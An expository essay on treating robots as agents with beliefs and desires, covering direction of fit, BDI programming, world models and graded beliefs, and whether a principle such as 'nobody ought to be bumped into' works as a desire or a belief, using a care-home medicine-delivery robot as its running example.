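# Describing a robot as an agent with beliefs and desires: world models, principles and reasons for action

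## Beliefs, desires and a simple robot that seems to have them

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is something that acts rather than merely moves. A person crossing a road is an agent, but a stone rolling down a hill is not. We usually explain what an agent does by citing its beliefs, which represent how things are, and its desires, which represent how things are to be. Computer scientists adopted this vocabulary in the 1980s for designing programs, and it suits robots fairly well. An autonomous robot needs a world model, an internal description of its surroundings that can often also predict the effects of an action. It may also contain principles, which are general standards about how things ought to be or what ought to be done. The world model looks like a set of beliefs and the principles look like desires, so a robot might justify an action much as people do, by showing that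 it conforms to both. How far this description holds is a question for both engineers and philosophers.

### Explaining an action

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Mr. Xi, who gets up and heads for the fridge. When asked why, he says that he is thirsty and that there is a drink in the fridge. His answer cites a desire to quench his thirst and a belief about how he might do so, and both are needed to explain why he heads for the fridge. He would have gone somewhere else if he had thought the fridge was empty, and the drink would have given him no reason to get up if he hadn't been thirsty.

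These two halves match the premises of what philosophers, following Aristotle, call a practical syllogism. The major premise gives the goal, and the minor premise gives the agent's view of how to reach it. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson built the modern philosophy of action on this pattern in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, both held that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Davidson also held that the belief and the desire cause the action, and this has been the dominant view for decades. Anscombe, like Wittgenstein before her, inspired the opposing view that a reason makes sense of an action or justifies it without causing it.

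This dispute matters for robots because a machine could print out a belief and a desire that make its movement look sensible while some other part of its controller turned the wheels. On the causal view, the printed belief and desire would not be the robot's reason for moving, however sensible they made the movement look.

A matching belief and desire also do not guarantee the action. Xi may be thirsty and know about the drink but stay on the couch because another desire is stronger. To predict what he will do, we need to know the relative strengths of his desires as well as their contents. Most philosophers of action now also recognise intention as a third state. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that it does not reduce to belief and desire.

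### Which way the correction runs

A belief and a desire can have the same content, as when one person believes that the door is shut and another wants it shut. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (David Sobel and David Copp, 2001) quotes Anscombe's story about the difference. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's purchases don't match his shopping list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the detective's record, and a desire is like the shopping list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world and is true or false, whereas a desire is something for the world to match and is satisfied or unsatisfied.

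In 1994 the philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what the two states do. When someone has a perception with the content that *p* is not so, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes the person to bring *p* about. An engineer can use this description almost unchanged, because it doesn't mention feeling or consciousness. If a robot's map marks a corridor as empty, that entry is removed when the camera detects a person there. A goal entry that marks a bottle as upright stays in place when the camera detects the bottle on its side, and it starts the arm moving.

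Sobel and Copp think the account fails, mainly because of the perception that is supposed to drive out the belief. If that perception already includes a belief that *p* is not so, then Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it is only an appearance, the claim is false, since people often ignore appearances. An experienced driver, for example, sees what look like puddles on a hot road and still believes that the road is dry. Sobel and Copp also describe desires that vanish when the account says they should persist, such as that of Sue, a fair-weather football fan who stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. They think it doesn't help to say instead that beliefs *ought* to change to fit the world, because that relies on the contrast between being true and being satisfied, which the account was supposed to explain.

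These are good objections to using direction of fit to define belief and desire from scratch. They matter less to someone examining a robot, who can identify the sensor and the rule by which its readings change the map without first calling a reading a belief. The puddle example still applies to robots, though. A competent vision system discounts some of its input, such as reflections on a polished floor, so contrary readings overwrite the map only when the system rates them as reliable. Direction of fit works better here as a test of whether a state is corrected to fit the world or the world is changed to fit the state. On this view, a belief is a state that represents how things are and is mistaken if things are otherwise, and a desire is a state that represents how things are to be and moves the agent to make them so.

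### The robot that sets bottles upright

In *Group Agency* (2011), a book mainly about companies, courts and states, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit consider how little a machine needs before this vocabulary applies to it. Their motivating example of an agent is a robot, which Pettit (2023) describes again in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's one goal is for certain objects on a flat surface to stand upright. Its receptors continually scan the glasses, cups and bottles on a table to determine which are upright and which are on their sides. When a bottle has fallen over, the robot moves to it on wheels, grasps it and levers it up.

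Pettit compares the robot to a sunflower, which also reliably achieves something by keeping itself turned towards the sun. If the sunflower is not an agent, pursuing a purpose cannot be enough for agency. Unlike the sunflower, the robot is also flexible. Bottles differ in size, shape, distance and direction, so no single fixed movement will set them all upright. The robot must register the details of each case, and the resulting state must keep guiding its movements until the bottle stands. It therefore needs representations of its surroundings as well as a goal. Pettit leaves open what kind of representations these are.

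List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent by three conditions. It has states that represent its surroundings, which are its beliefs. It has other states that motivate it to make the world a certain way, which are its desires or goals. It can also act on its surroundings, guided by both. List gives the example of a person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, desires tea and goes to get some. The definition doesn't require emotions or a capacity for moral reasoning, which adult humans also have, and List counts autonomous robots among the things that can meet it. Others require more. Davidson, for example, thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.

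Pettit distinguishes two ways the robot can fail. Odd lighting may mislead it about the position of a glass, which is an epistemic failure. Or it may correctly register a glass at the table's edge but knock it to the floor while trying to right it, which is a practical failure. An observer sees a glass in the wrong position in both cases, but fixing the first failure requires better perception, while fixing the second requires a better arm.

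### From a goal to a principle

For a robot that works among people, the analogy replaces the scan of the table with a larger world model, which serves as the robot's beliefs. It replaces the goal about bottles with broader principles, which serve as the robot's desires.

A principle is not quite the same thing as a goal, however. "Set this bottle upright" is a one-off goal, and once the bottle stands there is nothing left to do. "Nobody ought to be bumped into" has no such finishing point. It covers every trip the robot will ever make, and the most one can say at any moment is that the robot has kept to it so far. It also makes no demands for much of the time. A robot on its charger in an empty room has nothing to do on its account, though the principle still applies. (The goal of Pettit's robot is already halfway there, since it covers whatever falls over next.)

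Recent designs for artificial agents mark this difference in various ways. *Who and Where Am I?* (2026) describes a humanoid agent whose values, which are long-term motivations, are kept separate from its desires, which are immediate and depend on the situation, as in "I want to eat". The agent's values and beliefs together shape its desires at a given time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "intention" for a standing commitment to bring about, preserve, avoid or respect something. Such a commitment can stay inactive until the situation calls for it.

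Other writers define "desire" broadly enough to include principles. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of different states or assignments of utility to them. A ranking suits a principle well, because on every trip a world in which the robot bumps into nobody ranks above one in which it bumps into somebody. But the principle is about what ought to happen, and a person might simply believe that nobody ought to be bumped into, which casts some doubt on whether a principle is a desire at all.

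### What BDI refers to

Much of the engineering goes under the abbreviation BDI, for belief-desire-intention. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) distinguishes three uses of the term: a philosophical theory, a family of logics and a way of programming. The theory is Bratman's account of human beings as planning agents. The logics, above all that of Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, define beliefs, goals and intentions exactly, in terms of possible worlds branching through time. The programming tradition goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), and its programs keep beliefs, goals and plans as data structures. The three have never matched very closely. Rao and Georgeff (1995) complained that theories and implementations had grown up "with little or no connection between them", and set out to join them. *The Belief-Desire-Intention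 Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) notes that early BDI systems stored only simple facts about the current state of the world, without "or" or "if", so they could not store the belief that "someone is in the corridor or in the lift". Martha Pollack, a contributor to Georgeff, Pell and colleagues' *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, added that a programmer can use PRS and ignore Bratman's claims about intention altogether. Knowing that a robot runs a BDI program therefore tells us how its software is organised, but rather little about whether the robot fits Bratman's theory.

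### Having beliefs, or only seeming to

Agiollo and Omicini report a distinction in the literature on multi-agent systems between strong agents, which designers build around explicit notions such as belief and goal, and weak agents, which merely run autonomously. A strong agent's beliefs can be found in its program. Georgeff remarks in the panel discussion with Pollack that a belief may be no more than the value of a variable or a row in a database, and that a goal may be just as simple. The stored item's function matters more than its form. In Georgeff's account, conventional software does not keep a record of why it executes each task, so it cannot recover from a failure unless a programmer foresaw it. A program that stores its goal can find another way to reach it, just as a traveller who misses a train can find another route because they remember the destination.

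The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes an imaginary robot at the other extreme from Pettit's. It moves forward, sweeps its camera around and averages the colour values in the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires a laser at the corresponding part of the scene and then continues. Anyone watching would conclude that it is a robot for destroying blue objects. Yet the program as described contains no entry for a blue object and no goal of reducing their number. It also doesn't check whether the laser hit anything, whereas Pettit's robot keeps adjusting until the bottle stands.

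Someone wrote the beliefs and goals into some machines, while an observer merely attributes them to others. This distinction does not settle which machines really have beliefs. Pettit's conditions concern what a system does with its representations, so a robot might meet them without any data structure labelled "belief", for instance if it learned its behaviour from examples. Nor is the label enough, since a programmer can attach it to a variable that nothing else in the program reads. Philosophers also disagree about what justifies ascribing beliefs. Daniel Dennett ties the ascription of mental states to success in predicting behaviour, while most defenders of the causal theory require the right internal states with the right contents.

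### A robot with medicine to deliver

In an invented example, a care home resident needs medicine, and a robot must make sure the resident gets it. The robot can carry it down a short corridor or a long one, or hand it to a nurse.

| Option | Time until the medicine arrives | Risk of bumping into someone |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 2 minutes | 4% |
| Long corridor | 6 minutes | 1% |
| Hand the medicine to a nurse | 15 minutes | none |

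The figures in the table are part of the robot's world model, and so of its beliefs. The 4% is the product of two estimates, a 20% chance that someone is in the short corridor and a 20% chance of a bump if someone is there (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The robot also has two principles that function as desires, that nobody ought to be bumped into and that medicine ought to arrive within 5 minutes.

Direction of fit sorts these items fairly easily, though probabilities need some care. The robot might estimate a 20% chance that someone is in the corridor. If someone is there half the time over many trips, the estimate is wrong and has to change, but finding the corridor empty once doesn't make it wrong. If the robot bumps into people, the principle against bumping stays the same and the robot's conduct has to change. Pettit's two kinds of failure also apply to the robot. It might miss a resident because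 of glare from a window, or it might detect the resident but brake too late.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Anscombe and Davidson both held that this is one event, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting a burglar", but still something the person did. By the same reasoning, if the robot takes the short corridor and bumps into someone, its trip would be intentional as a delivery and unintentional as a collision, and the collision would still be something the robot did.

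No option is certain to satisfy both principles. Only the short corridor gets the medicine there in time, but only going to the nurse removes the risk of bumping into someone. BDI allows this conflict because it requires an agent's intentions to be consistent, but not its desires. As a result, we can explain either choice with a belief and a desire. We could say that the robot took the short corridor because that takes 2 minutes and medicine ought to arrive within 5, or that it went to the nurse because that carries no risk and nobody ought to be bumped into. Both explanations are as good as Xi's, but neither shows which option the robot should have chosen.

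The long corridor is certain to miss the deadline and still carries some risk. If all lateness is equally bad, the nurse option is safer and no worse on time, so the robot has no reason to use the long corridor. The corridor is a sensible compromise only if arriving one minute late is a smaller failing than arriving ten minutes late, which the principle as it stands does not specify.

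## Building the world model that serves as the robot's beliefs

The care-home robot estimates a 4% risk of bumping into someone in the short corridor, partly because it estimates a 20% chance that someone is there. The 20% could come from records of earlier trips, but the robot should update it using camera images from the current trip. Each image is only a grid of colour values, and the principle against bumping is about people, so the robot needs several stages of software to detect people from those values.

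### From a sensor reading to a stored statement

*An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* (Parmoun and Esfandiari) describes Hermes, a robot built to carry mail through the tunnels under Carleton University in Ottawa. Hermes measures distances with a laser scanner and finds its approximate position from Bluetooth beacons, because GPS and internet coverage in the tunnels are poor. Its agent program runs in Jason, a widely used BDI language. Separate code detects walls and intersections from the laser distances and identifies the nearest beacon by its signal strength. It sends the agent program short statements, such as "facingWall" with a distance and an angle, or "bumperPressed", rather than the raw distances.

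This code detects a wall from the distances and reduces it to a statement that a plan can use. The maze-exploring robot in *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026) also separates perception, written in C and C++, from deliberation, written in AgentSpeak, the language on which Jason is based. The reduction saves a lot of computing, but the agent program can't reason about anything that the earlier code has discarded. If that code reports only "obstacle", the program can't apply a principle about people, because it can't distinguish a resident from a laundry cart.

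The statements go into the belief base, where the program stores its beliefs. The belief base also holds information that doesn't come from the sensors. Hermes, for example, stores its speed settings and any instruction about the next intersection, which it receives only once and must remember until it gets there. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) tracks its environment, the objects in it, its own internals and its user. In *My Body, My Perceptions*, Lazarin, Pantoja and Viterbo (2026) want BDI agents to perceive more of their own bodies, including their position and movement. A robot that doesn't register how far its tray sticks out can bump into someone even if it has measured that person's position perfectly.

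The belief base also has to change as the surroundings do. AgentSpeak itself has no mechanism for this, according to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), but Jason lets agents update their beliefs from perceptions. In the standard BDI design that Agiollo and Omicini describe, a belief revision function compares each new input with the existing beliefs and keeps the two from contradicting each other. The simplest rule is to keep the latest reading. This works when a resident walks into a corridor that was empty a moment ago, but less well when the camera detects nobody and the laser scanner detects something at knee height, because the later reading may be the worse one. Plans usually have conditions that test beliefs, so a single entry such as "corridor empty" may decide which plan the robot adopts.

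Updating also takes time. Hermes sends Jason new beliefs every 0.1 seconds, and Jason usually finishes reasoning well within that limit. A cycle is occasionally slow because no plan fits the current beliefs and Jason has to check them all. A queue holds up to ten messages in the meantime, so no data is lost, but a reading could be a second old by the time the program handles it. In that second, a robot moving at one metre per second would have travelled a metre. *ARGO* (2016) had already identified updating the belief base as a possible bottleneck for robots programmed in Jason.

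### Why designers call it belief

Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, call this stored information belief rather than knowledge because it has to describe only the *likely* state of the surroundings. The designers have built in assumptions, for instance about how accurate the sensors are or how fast conditions change, and those assumptions sometimes fail. A robot can then have "corridor empty" in its belief base while someone is standing in the corridor. That entry can't be knowledge, because it is false, but it will guide the robot's wheels just as a true one would.

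Even perfect sensors would not remove the problem, because they cover only part of the scene at any time. Rao and Georgeff's example is an air-traffic system for Sydney airport. The system received wind measurements from some aircraft at some times and places, and could never measure the whole wind field at once. The care-home robot likewise can't see round the corner at the far end of the corridor, so it has to rely on what it stored earlier or on an assumption.

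### Probably empty, or simply empty

Suppose the robot's camera detects 90% of the people who are there and reports a person in 10% of empty corridors. Over 100 trips, someone is in the short corridor on 20, and the camera reports a person on 18 of those. It also reports a person on 8 of the 80 trips when the corridor is empty. So 18 of its 26 reports of a person are correct, and a report of "person" raises the chance that someone is there from 20% to 69%. On the other 74 trips the camera reports "nobody" and is wrong on 2, so that report lowers the chance to 2.7%. Multiplying each chance by the 20% chance of a bump if someone is there gives the risk of a bump.

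Many robots don't keep such figures. Rao and Georgeff's logics reduce probabilities to 0 or 1, so the agent either believes a statement or doesn't. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the robot treats anything under 50% as false and anything over 50% as true.

| Camera report | Chance that someone is there | Risk of a bump | Yes-or-no belief | Risk according to that belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
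| None yet | 20% | 4% | Nobody is there | 0% |
| "Person" | 69% | 14% | Someone is there | 20% |
| "Nobody" | 2.7% | 0.5% | Nobody is there | 0% |

The yes-or-no robot believes the corridor is clear before it has looked. It therefore believes the short corridor takes 2 minutes and carries no risk, so the corridor satisfies both principles and they no longer conflict. The robot also has no reason to look first, since looking can't reduce a risk of zero. If it never looks, it will still bump into someone on about 4 trips in 100. A report of "person" instead makes the robot overestimate the risk.

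Many planning systems make a similar mistake with the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact not known to be true as false. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, tested an alternative on a simulated household robot. The robot uses a planner rather than a BDI program, but it has the same need for beliefs. They asked a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, questions such as "Is the cabinet currently open?" and read off the probabilities it gave to "true", "false" and "null". If "null" was the most probable, meaning that the image didn't settle the question, they left the stored belief unchanged. Otherwise they combined the new probability with the old one.

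Their rule gives the same answer as the count of trips above. The odds that someone is in the corridor start at 1 to 4. The camera is nine times as likely to report "person" when someone is there as when nobody is, so one report raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. A second report would raise them to 81 to 4, or 95%, but only if the camera's errors are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, a life-size poster of a nurse caused the same error both times.

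The planner then looks for one plan that works in all of the most likely situations. In one task, the robot has to put a book on a shelf, and a radio behind its gripper can look like a book in its hand. A robot with yes-or-no beliefs mistakes the radio for the book and goes to the shelf without the book. The graded version accounts for both possibilities by choosing a plan that works either way. It completed 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium ones and 66.7% of hard ones, compared with 40%, 21.4% and 0% for a version that treated each answer as either true or false.

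These differences are large, but the test sets were probably small, since the percentages all match fractions with denominators of 15, 14 or 9. Grading may not explain all of the improvement, because the graded system also carried evidence over from earlier views and had its own rules for when to plan again. On medium and hard tasks, its first plan was valid no more often than the other system's, so its advantage there came later in the task.

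Graded beliefs, however, take a lot of computation. Ten yes-or-no statements can combine in 1,024 ways and twenty in more than a million, and the robot may have to spread its probabilities over all of them. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) note in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* that the traditional methods of doing this remain intractable for camera images. Small errors also add up. Azran and colleagues prove that their planner will take the true situation into account if the errors in all its statements sum to less than a chosen threshold, which can't exceed 1. Twenty statements that are each off by 5 percentage points already sum to 1, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the plan may still work.

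*Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework* found existing BDI programs poorly suited to uncertain surroundings, partly because they depend on quick decisions. Yes-or-no beliefs are good enough for much of what a robot does. Hermes follows tunnel walls reliably with them, and an error of a few centimetres there hardly matters. The care-home robot needs degrees of belief for the few statements, such as "someone is in the corridor", where even a 20% chance of being true should affect what it does.

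### Predicting what an action would cause

To choose a corridor, the robot needs to know the current facts and also predict what would happen in each corridor. The "2 minutes" and "4%" in the care-home example are such predictions. Rao and Georgeff even call plans a special form of belief, because a plan includes a claim about how to bring something about. Such a claim, for example "this corridor leads to the resident's room", can turn out false if someone has locked a door.

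A program can also learn to predict. The system in *One Life to Learn* (2025) explored a game-like environment and built a symbolic model of its rules. For each of three scenarios, such as a badly weakened character fighting two zombies, its developers wrote a better and a worse plan and ran both in the learned model and in the real environment. The model ranked the better plan higher all three times, even though the plans averaged about 18 steps. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

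The care-home robot also needs its model to predict the outcome of each plan accurately, not just to pick the better of two plans. A model could correctly predict that the short corridor is faster than the long one but estimate 4 minutes for the long one when it takes 6. The robot would then expect to meet its 5-minute deadline by taking the long corridor, when it would always be late. Some designs run such predictions inside an ethical layer, a separate part of the controller that compares possible tasks against principles, and the same error would make that layer's comparisons unreliable too.

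### What a principle needs from the model

Hermes shares its tunnels with students and staff. Its collision plan starts when "bumperPressed" enters the belief base, and the robot then backs up and turns a little to get round the obstacle. If someone added the principle that nobody ought to be bumped into, the robot could apply it only after a bump, and even then it couldn't tell from "bumperPressed" whether it had hit a student or a mail cart. To prevent bumps, its world model would need to represent people and predict contact with them.

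For the care-home robot, somebody has to decide what goes into those entries. A detector trained mainly on pictures of people standing up may miss a resident who has fallen or is lying under a blanket, the people a bump could hurt most. Somebody also has to define "bump" and decide whether it includes brushing against a sleeve, or pushing a walking frame out of reach without touching its owner. If the model records only contact between the robot and a body, pushing the frame away doesn't violate the principle, even if the people who wrote it meant to forbid that.

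Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would act wrongly if its inputs were incorrect. Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight, and it drives into the cans. The robot had the right rule, but its model didn't include the fact that going straight would knock down the tower.

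A programmer can add that connection, but must then also handle a tower hidden behind another one and a tower that would topple into its neighbour. Each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting the cans, adds more cases. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to an action and which stay unchanged. Briggs uses Dennett's story of three robots to show why adding more rules doesn't solve it. The first robot misses an obvious consequence of its action. The second gets lost deducing consequences that are irrelevant to the task. The third also fails, because it is too busy listing irrelevant consequences in order to ignore them. Similarly, a care-home robot that checked every possible effect of entering a corridor would never get to deliver medicine, but one that checked only for people directly ahead could miss someone about to open a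 door.

People can also put false beliefs into the model by talking to the robot. In Briggs's story, the next version believes whatever it hears, so the operator tells it that its sensor is broken and the red tower is green. The programmers then make it trust its own sensors over the operator's word. The operator then says that the owner has given the tower away, which no sensor can check, and the robot knocks it down. A further version stops believing the operator altogether after one forbidden order. That defeats the trickster but makes the robot useless to an honest user who mixed up the towers and can't explain the mistake to it.

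A liar chooses what to say for its effect on the robot, so the robot can't treat what people say like readings from a camera, whose errors have a known rate and don't depend on what the robot is about to do. Briggs concludes that the robot must work out what people believe and intend. It could ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that going straight will destroy the tower and still wants the robot to go ahead. Then it has to judge whether the answers are honest, and Briggs offers no full solution to that.

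Other people's beliefs matter even when nobody is lying. A resident who has seen the robot will probably let it pass, while one who hasn't may step backwards into its path. The 20% chance of a bump is therefore an average over very different encounters. Alqithami (2026) presents a way to represent what different observers believe about the same situation in *The Observer–Situation Lattice*, and tests it on classic theory-of-mind tasks, which require an agent to work out what someone else believes.

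### A robot with moral beliefs

The computer scientist Erik Sandewall has proposed a design that puts a robot's factual and moral information in separate but connected parts. A perception system keeps a world model up to date, and a planning system suggests actions and predicts their results. Sandewall adds a Moral Belief System, which labels situations and actions as good or bad, possibly on a scale, and can filter the actions the planner suggests. If the planner works towards goals, the Moral Belief System checks the goal and then the side effects of each plan. The robot must drop or amend any plan with unacceptable side effects.

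This is an outline and not a tested machine, but it shows how the two parts depend on each other. Sandewall requires moral statements to use the terms of the world model, so labeling "robot touches person" as "bad" has no effect unless the planner can predict that event. Checking side effects also faces Briggs's difficulty, because the filter can reject only side effects the planner has predicted.

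A robot's desires can also affect its beliefs. Sandewall suggests that when a robot's inclinations conflict, it might suspect a fault in its world model and reconsider part of it. This could be useful if the conflict prompts the robot to look down the corridor again. But if the robot lowered its estimate of the probability that someone is there just to resolve the conflict, that would be wishful thinking. The belief should change because of evidence about the corridor, and wanting to deliver the medicine on time is not evidence of whether anyone is there. Sandewall also worries about robots with "too much morality and autonomy" for their common sense, such as one that watches public spaces and sends in a task force whenever it predicts something bad.

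### Learned components in BDI programs

Some BDI programs now get beliefs from learned components, but there has been little research on sensing or belief revision in these programs. Of the 98 papers that Agiollo and Omicini surveyed in 2025, 46 deal with how an agent represents its beliefs, only 8 with sensing and 7 with belief revision. Most of those 7 turn sensor outputs into beliefs without resolving conflicts between them. Agiollo and Omicini found no framework for connecting advanced learned sensing to popular BDI languages such as Jason. They also warn that neural networks can be overconfident, so predictions made with 95% confidence may be right less than 95% of the time.

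One way to limit the damage is to have the network propose beliefs and other software decide whether to accept them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this division for generative models, with explicit rules for adopting and revising what they propose. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton (2026) describes an agent in which a language model does more, producing the beliefs, desires and intentions itself. At each stage, the program gives the model a description of how later stages will use its output. The model also has to output the conditions that should hold after a plan has run, so that the program can check whether they do.

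Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), in *An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics*, built a program with explicit rules of this kind. Although the program isn't a robot, it has to answer almost the same question as the care-home robot, whether there are people in a room and how many. A learned model estimates this from a smart building's sensors and passes the estimate and a confidence score to a Jason agent. The agent accepts high-confidence estimates. Otherwise it uses hand-written rules or declines to answer, and it records the reason each time.

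Deconto and colleagues tested the program on data from which they had deleted readings to imitate failing sensors. The agent stepped in about 210 times per run and was right in roughly 75% of those cases. That figure overstates the agent's contribution, because in every run it made more correct interventions than the learned model had made errors, so some of its "corrections" must have replaced answers that were already right. The record of reasons may be more valuable, since it lets an investigator see whether a belief came from the learned model or from a fallback rule.

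### How wrong beliefs show in behaviour

The care-home robot's beliefs can go wrong at any of these stages, and the faults look different from outside.

| What is wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The camera misses someone | Drives on at full speed and brakes late or not at all |
| The camera reports someone who isn't there | Avoids an empty corridor and delivers late |
| The belief is out of date | Steers around the place where a visitor stood a moment ago |
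| The model lacks a category | Does well with most people but keeps hitting residents who are lying down |
| The model lacks a consequence | Refuses to push a walking frame away but does so when told to "go straight" |
| The robot believes a false statement from a person | Enters a corridor that its own camera shows to be occupied |
| The robot considers too many consequences | Stands still while the medicine gets later |

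A robot's behaviour doesn't always show what went wrong. A robot waiting outside an empty corridor may be responding to a false alarm, or to a report that was correct but is now out of date. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that compare the state they expected with the one they observe and try to explain any mismatch. The cause may be a wrong perception, a flawed model of how things change or a hidden factor. An engineer can make the same comparison afterwards if the robot has logged its beliefs along with its movements.

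With graded beliefs, a single bump may not indicate a fault. After a report of "nobody", the robot should expect to bump into someone on about 5 trips in 1,000. If it bumps into someone on 50, at least one of its estimates is badly wrong. The camera may be missing more than 10% of people, or the corridor may be busier than the records suggested.

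## Deciding whether a principle is a desire, a belief or a standing policy

The care-home robot's principles work like desires by the test of direction of fit. But people also believe, doubt and argue about claims like "nobody ought to be bumped into". The robot's builder has to decide where to store this principle. It could go in the belief base next to "the corridor is empty", in a list of goals, or in standing instructions about which route to take. Philosophers have argued about the same question in people since the eighteenth century, and some of their arguments bear directly on what the robot will do.

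### Whether a belief can move anyone

David Hume called reason the slave of the passions. In *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999; first published 1996), David Lewis says more plainly that our actions serve our values according to our credences. A credence is a degree of belief, such as the robot's 20% for someone being in the corridor. On this Humean theory of motivation, an agent that knew everything about both corridors but wanted nothing would have no motive to take either. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu, 2008) defends a strong version on which every action requires a desire. If that is right, a principle that affects what an agent does must either be a desire or work together with one.

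*Desire as belief*, a 1988 paper by Lewis (1999), describes a case in which a belief about what is good seems to defeat desire. Your philosophy department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, one without enthusiasm or pleasure in the prospect, and that cold desires can move us too.

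Presumably all of a robot's desires would be cold, so the Humean theory is easy to apply to robots. But if whatever moved you to vote for Meane counts as a desire just because it moved you, no example could refute the theory. An anti-Humean can accept everything in the story and still hold that the belief alone moved you.

The disagreement is over whether someone could fully hold such a belief and remain unmoved. Humeans think so, but they can still criticise that person. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) quote Michael Smith, a defender of the Humean theory, who allows that rationality may require anyone with certain beliefs to have certain desires.

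Robots seem to be evidence for the Humean view here, since a programmer can easily store "nobody ought to be bumped into" without writing any code that acts on it. An anti-Humean could answer that such an entry is only a string of characters, not a belief about what ought to be. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, reports a similar suggestion from Andrew McGonigal that people whose judgements about the good don't move them may be using "good" for a different concept.

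### An "ought" in the content or in the attitude

According to Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, most philosophers since Hume have assumed that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. The main rival is the evaluative theory, that to desire something is to represent it as good. Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, rejects both and proposes that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be.

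Lauria keeps desires distinct from beliefs by separating the content of a state from its mode, the way the state represents that content. A belief represents its content as actual. If I believe that nobody ought to be bumped into, the "ought" is part of the content. If I desire that nobody be bumped into, the content is simply that nobody is bumped into, and the "ought" belongs to the mode. Roughly the same distinction applies to the robot, whose belief base would need the entry "it ought to be that there are no bumps", while its list of goals would need only "no bumps".

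Lauria objects to the evaluative theory partly because evaluations resemble beliefs. An evaluation is mistaken if the thing isn't good, whereas a frustrated desire needn't be a mistake. In *Desiderative Truth*, Lauria adds that something can be good without being something that ought to happen. For example, a boy called Kevin throws a tantrum because he wants to stay at the playground after two hours there. More play might well be good, but it isn't something that ought to happen. Similarly, it would be good if the resident's medicine arrived in 1 minute, but the robot's principle requires only that it arrive within 5.

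Lauria gives two cases against the motivational theory. In the first, Romeo wants to see Juliet and plans to write to her, but meets her by chance in Venice, so he gets what he wanted without doing anything to get it. In the second, depression has destroyed all of Romeo's dispositions to act, but he still wants Juliet to be well.

The depressed Romeo is believable because we can imagine how he feels. If a robot's stored state had no effect on its conduct, it is unclear what would still make that state a desire. Lauria holds that the mode of a desire doesn't reduce to its function, but an engineer has only functions to work with. For robots, it is therefore more useful to keep the requirement that a desire moves the agent and to accept Lauria's point that an "ought" can lie in how a system treats an entry.

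Lauria also discusses the "death of desire", the idea that a desire ends once we believe it is satisfied. Saying "I want to see Niagara Falls" while looking at them would be odd. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that this idea is a problem for the evaluative theory and for Lauria's own. Lauria concedes that general desires may be exceptions, since I can want to treat people with respect while believing that I do. A robot's principle has to be an exception of this kind. A program that deleted every goal it believed it had achieved would rightly delete "deliver this dose" after delivering it, but it would also delete "no bumps" the first time it found that it wasn't touching anyone.

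### What ought to be and what ought to be done

Lauria's theory concerns only the ought-to-be, which is about how things should be and doesn't give anyone a task. "Cancer ought not to exist" has this form, and so does "nobody ought to be bumped into". "The robot ought not to bump into anyone" is an ought-to-do, which is about what someone should do, as in "you ought to keep your promises".

A principle about what ought to be the case can require different conduct from a principle about what the robot ought to do. Suppose a nurse has already given a resident the medicine. If the robot's principle is that the resident ought to have the medicine, it has nothing left to do. If its principle is that it ought to deliver the medicine, it still has to make the delivery and may bring a second dose. Or suppose two residents are about to walk into each other. A principle that collisions ought not to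 happen gives the robot a reason to warn them, but a principle that the robot ought not to bump into anyone does not.

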